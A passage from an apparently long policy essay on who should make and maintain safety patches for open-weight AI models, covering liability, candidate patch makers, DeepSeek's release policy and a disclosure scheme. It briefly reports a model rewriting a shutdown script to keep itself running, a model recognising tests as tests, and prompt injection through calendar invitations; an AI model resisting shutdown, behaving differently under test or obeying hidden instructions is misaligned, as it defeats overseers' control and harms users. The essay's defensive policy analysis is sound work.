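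Another weakness of lists of conditions is that a distributor can meet them without checking that its patch is safe. The non-profit could have met all four conditions above without ever testing its adapter on a discharge letter. The Institute for Law & AI published an argument for strict liability on the grounds that laboratories should ask how to make their systems safe, not merely which requirements to meet. That argument also applies to volunteers, though with less force than to laboratories that profit from their models.

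If the law protects the non-profit and the developer has a good defence, the patient can recover only from the hospital. Often this will be enough, since hospitals carry insurance and this one chose the patch, knew how its assistant used letters, and was best placed to test it. But she gets nothing if the hospital shows that it took reasonable care, and a patient of a small clinic may win a judgment that the clinic cannot pay. A safe harbour with no provision for these cases would leave injured people to bear their own losses for the benefit of everyone else.

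A compensation fund could cover people harmed by safety patches. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, Congress set up a programme that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault. A small tax on each dose funds the programme. A levy on large model developers and hosting companies could fund a similar one for patches, although claims might be too rare to justify it.

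A new rule is less necessary in Europe because the Product Liability Directive already excludes non-commercial open-source software. A country could also limit negligence claims against patch makers, but could not remove claims that the directive guarantees. The directive also lets member states use national schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", to compensate people who cannot find a liable party or whose liable party is insolvent.

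## Governments, laboratories and civil society as patch makers

A safe harbour would make it less risky to publish a patch, but it wouldn't help anyone write a good one. A patch maker needs people who can train large models, the hardware to do it, early information about faults, and enough trust that strangers will install the result. It also has to be around two years later to correct its mistakes. None of the likely candidates has all of this, as a rough comparison shows:

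| | Government testing institutes | Rival laboratories | Universities and non-profits | Model hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong in testing, unproven in repair | Strong in both | Strong, but shown mostly on small models | Strong in distribution |
| Compute | Enough for most patches | Ample | Rented or borrowed | Depends on the owner |
| Information about faults | Sometimes before release | From their own models and tests | From public reports and their own tests | From users' complaints |
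| Independence | From companies, but not from ministers | Weak | Fairly strong, depending on funders | Limited by the owner's business |
| Legitimacy | Reasonable at home, poor abroad | Poor among a competitor's users | Fairly good | Good as distributors, doubtful as judges |
| Staying power | Good until priorities change | Good while it pays | Poor without long-term funding | Good |

### Governments

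Government institutes sometimes learn of a hazard before a model's weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it in between. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if it was directed to do so and given network access. They already have the test networks and records of the model's behaviour that a patch maker would otherwise have to produce, but neither institute seems to have published a repair for a company's model.

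A safety institute that made patches might end up evaluating its own work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, divide the people who govern open-weight models into builders, evaluators and implementers. They count safety institutes as evaluators and leave deploying safeguards to governments and other public bodies. An institute that made patches would be doing both jobs, so someone else would have to test the patches.

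Deployers may also suspect a government of hiding censorship or surveillance in a patch. A weight patch is a table of unexplained numbers, and such tables have raised similar suspicions in cryptography. IBM designed the cipher DES in the 1970s with some involvement from the US National Security Agency, and many people suspected that its tables contained a backdoor. In the 1990s the public learned that the tables protected DES against an attack that outsiders had not known about when it was designed. There was more reason to suspect Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST approved in 2006. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013, after leaked documents implicated the NSA, NIST told people to stop using it. CAISI is part of NIST, so a foreign bank that received a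 weight patch from CAISI could point to this precedent as a reason to worry.

Deployers are more suspicious of patches from foreign governments. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. No government can switch off a patch that a deployer has already installed, which should reassure deployers somewhat. But a company that runs open-weight models to avoid depending on the US or Chinese government is unlikely to want either to edit them.

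Governments usually outlast companies, but their priorities change. Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety standards in January 2025. A month later, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". A ministry's promise to fund five years of maintenance is more reliable if it has already transferred the money to another organisation.

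### Whether weights are protected speech

An American agency can publish its own patch without restricting anyone's speech. Constitutional difficulties arise if it forbids a hub to offer the unpatched model or requires developers to get a licence before publishing weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

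The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That reasoning fits weights poorly, since people don't read 116.8 billion numbers to learn what their author thinks. However, researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study them, and someone who trains a model to discuss Taiwan, or to avoid it, has chosen what it should say.

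If weights are speech, a licensing agency may have to follow rules like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban in court. Officials couldn't easily avoid those rules by pressuring a hub, because the court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. The protection would also cover patch makers, including those whose patches the government dislikes.

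### Rival laboratories

Laboratories such as OpenAI, Z.AI and Anthropic have the engineers and hardware to make patches, and those with stronger closed models have often encountered the same hazard months earlier. But a company that sells a closed model has a conflict of interest. It benefits when a free competitor gets a reputation for being dangerous, so it has more reason to publish a flaw than a patch for it. It could also publish a patch that makes the competitor's model slightly worse at ordinary tasks, and even if somebody noticed, it would be hard to prove that this was deliberate.

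A laboratory has more reason to patch another developer's model when it also hosts that model. Microsoft offered R1 to its own cloud customers and had reason to make it safer for them. But a company will maintain a patch only while it is interested in the product, and Microsoft stopped collecting new data for MAI-DS-R1, its patched version of R1, within months.

### Universities and non-profits

Finding faults takes few resources. Agarwal (2026) worked alone and published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* two weeks after the planned release of the weights. He compared Moonshot's hosted service, which had a filter, with the official weights run without one on another company's machines, and also ran three other models.

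The computing for a patch is also affordable. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the class of models with 3 trillion weights. At four bits each, these would take up

$$3 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.5 \text{ terabytes}$$

A patch maker training an adapter would need at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the frozen weights, and perhaps 40 to leave room for the training computation. At about $4 per processor-hour, roughly what Maiwald and colleagues paid, a day on 40 processors costs less than $4,000. A university can afford that, but it will have more trouble finding engineers who can split such a model across 40 processors and paying them to respond to complaints after the paper is published.

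Widely used software can still lack money for maintenance, as OpenSSL did. Before its Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the project received around $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. About a dozen technology companies then pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects. A safety patch maintained by one doctoral student would be at least as fragile, because the student may stop maintaining it after graduating.

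Money from developers can solve this problem, though it makes the recipients somewhat less independent. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes sensible terms for a paid evaluation. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. However, Concordia also helped write the risk framework that DeepSeek uses for its release decisions, which is a reason to want a second reviewer who had no part in writing it.

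### Model hubs

A hub can influence whether people use a patch even if it didn't train it, because it controls what they see when they look for the model. Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia, sells the processors that run open models, whoever made them. It probably has an interest in patches that make businesses more comfortable with open weights, and less interest in prominent warnings that reduce downloads. A hub is therefore more useful distributing patches under published rules than making them or judging which ones are good.

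### When the developer does not act

The best argument for third-party patches is that some developers cannot or will not repair their models. Companies close, lose the staff who trained an old model, or move on to other work. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known weakness in one DeepSeek model could still be exploited in its successor. Safety practice also varies widely between companies, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

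DeepSeek has since become more open about safety. DIGITIMES wrote in September 2025 that the company had reportedly completed an evaluation of severe risks without publishing it, and that Chinese firms kept such information quiet to avoid hurting market confidence. In 2026 DeepSeek paid for Concordia's public assessment. On 3 December it published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights. The next day, the news site Guancha noticed that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. Copies remained in circulation, but it is unclear whether the policy still stands.

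ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains how it works. DeepSeek considers hosted release and open release separately. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without its external filters on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a level in each area:

| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
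|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Only if the analysis documents a safety margin |

The levels are relative, so a stronger release by a competitor makes it easier for DeepSeek's next model to qualify as L1. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model adds little to what an attacker can already download. But the standard also loosens whenever another developer takes a risk. The ethics committee consists of DeepSeek staff and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

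Most of DeepSeek's policy concerns the time before release. According to the technology site Zhidx, the company prefers safeguards for L2 models that still work once the weights are public. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, choose another version or remove dangerous capabilities. After release, it follows news and research about the model and accepts reports through a published contact address. Guancha adds that when safety results are worse than expected, the company looks for the cause and adjusts its training data, training methods or detection. Those adjustments could improve the hosted service or the next model. None of these accounts mentions a promise to publish a patch or corrected weights for people who have already downloaded a model, so the policy doesn't appear to provide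 for fixes after release.

Waiting for the next model can take months. Concordia compared DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor, 0424. If those numbers are dates, the two versions are 111 days apart. The newer model was substantially safer, but attacks that adapted to its answers still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. A company that had fine-tuned the April version would have waited almost four months for the safety improvements, and would then have had to decide whether to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model.

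### False reassurance and neglected duties

A patch can make deployers overconfident. Suppose it prevents a share $e$ of the harm from each use, and deployers respond by using the model $k$ times as often in risky settings. The harm is then $k(1-e)$ times what it was. With $e = 0.6$, total harm increases if $k$ is above 2.5. That would be a large increase in use, but a hospital that had kept a model away from patients might well start using it with them after installing something called a safety patch.

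Test results can make a patched model seem safer than it is. Concordia often found signs that the DeepSeek model recognised two standard tests as tests, and warns readers to be careful with those results. A patch could likewise improve behaviour mostly when the model appears to be under test. Makers can reduce the risk of false confidence by naming a patch after the fault it addresses and reporting the remaining failure rate beside the improvement. A description such as "Reduces obedience to instructions hidden in calendar invitations from 40% to 4%" is unlikely to persuade anyone that the model is now safe with medical records.

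Free repairs might also let developers neglect safety. They already pass some of the work to others, even though there are hardly any patch makers to encourage them. In a 2025 paper quoted by tech360.tv, DeepSeek advised people who build services on open models to "adopt comparable risk control measures". A public record of who reported each fault, when the developer heard about it and who repaired it would make such neglect more embarrassing. A developer that didn't mind the embarrassment would still save money, but its users would be better off with the patch.

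### Who may define safety

Microsoft and Huawei changed the same model in opposite political directions, and more patch makers will produce more such disagreements. Deployers can't resolve them by installing every patch, because patches often interfere with one another.

The harder a patch is to refuse, the more authority its maker needs. A university that uploads an adapter needs hardly any, because anyone can ignore the adapter. A hub that changes the standard download makes a choice for people who may never notice, so it should at least publish its reasons and keep the original one click away. A government that forbids the original needs a law, and in a democracy it should be able to defend that law in court.

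There is also more agreement about hazards than the quarrel over R1 suggests. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which also worry British and American institutes. A patch that removes a backdoor should be welcome in both China and the United States. There is less agreement on "harmful manipulation", which in DeepSeek's policy includes influencing large numbers of people by persuasion or deception. Persuasion that one country considers manipulation may be ordinary election campaigning in another. Patch makers who want users in many countries should keep to hazards that political opponents both recognise, and publish any change to political answers as a separate file.

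Even for a narrow patch, the maker has to judge how many harmless chemistry questions a model may refuse in order to block one dangerous answer. A school and a chemical company will disagree about that for good reasons, so the maker might offer two strengths of the patch and let each choose.

### Filters, replacement models and checks before release

The money and staff for patches might do more good if they went to external filters instead. In Concordia's tests, external filters raised DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, with the largest gain in biology. In the loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them. AISI considers filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Weight patches also help most in those cases.

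A deployer with an exposed chatbot should therefore usually begin with a filter, which it can install without changing a model it has already tested. But the filter has to run on every request and may miss a dangerous action that looks harmless on its own. A patch merged into the weights adds no computation when the model runs. A deployer can use both, and one that removes its filter because it has installed a patch may lose more protection than it gained.

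The other alternative is for the developer to release a replacement model. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced similar steps for their advanced models. A developer can do this more thoroughly than an outsider because it controls all of training. But K3.1 Pro still matched a closed Anthropic model in AISI's network tests. Even if these steps make a new model safer than it would otherwise have been, it can still be more dangerous than the one it replaces.

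Checks before release prevent problems that no patch can repair later. AISI's researchers think the two most important techniques for open-weight models are careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights, in which testers fine-tune the model to see how much harm it could do. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Kimi K3's eleven planned days as a hosted service gave two governments time to test it but left Moonshot little time to act on what they found.

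For biological weapons and other catastrophic misuse, nearly all the effort should come before release, because the most dangerous users won't install a patch. But work done before release doesn't help the copies already in use, and different people can do the two kinds of work. A university that can't influence Moonshot's training data may still be able to fix a prompt-injection fault in a model that thousands of companies run.

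### A workable arrangement

The arrangement described here combines practices from software security with terms that model evaluators already use. No source proposes it as a whole.

A university team might find that an open model obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations. It would send the developer a private report with examples, a way to reproduce the fault and, once it had one, a draft patch. The developer would then have 45 days to publish a fix, show that it needs a little longer, or decline. CERT/CC, the American vulnerability-coordination centre, normally gives software makers the same period. FAR.AI already follows a related rule, according to Struppek and colleagues. It tells developers about faults they can fix and tells the wider community about faults they can't fix or haven't fixed. If attackers are already using the fault, the team should publish its patch as soon as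 the tests are finished.

The patch should change one behaviour. Before training the final version, the team publishes pass marks, for example that the model obeys fewer than 5% of hidden instructions in invitations it has not seen, and that false refusals rise by less than one percentage point. Meeting such a standard takes more testing than most makers have done. To distinguish false-refusal rates of $p_1 = 4\%$ and $p_2 = 5\%$ reliably, using separate prompts for each version of the model, the team needs roughly

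$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

prompts per version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number.

Two outside reviewers then test the patch, preferably from countries whose governments distrust each other. They get the weights, the training examples and the adapter. Concordia had less access when it tested DeepSeek's model, which it could reach only through an online interface. Concordia's contract terms would work well here: a fixed fee, tests designed by the reviewer, and no veto for the patch maker. The reviewers' reports go online with the patch, along with any objection from the developer.

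A named organisation maintains the patch until a published date, perhaps two years away. It answers reports of harm, tests the patch on new derivatives and withdraws it if it does damage. If the developer publishes its own fix, the maintainer compares the two and retires its patch once the official one is at least as good. The maintainer also deposits its training data and code with another institution, so that somebody can take over if it runs out of money. After the end date, the download page carries a notice that nobody maintains the patch any longer.

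No single candidate should do all of this. A government institute could supply tests and pay the reviewers, and a rival laboratory could lend processors without choosing the training examples. The university, or preferably a non-profit with permanent engineers, would make and maintain the patch, and the hub would link to it from the original model's page. Large hosting companies have the most to gain and could reasonably pay for the maintenance, as technology companies eventually did for OpenSSL. If nobody will commit to two years of maintenance, the team should publish the finding and a filter without changing the weights.

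Patching the calendar fault would make a good trial, because deployers would want the patch to protect themselves. Three or four hosts could install it for some customers and not others, then report how many attacks succeeded and how many customers asked for the old model back.
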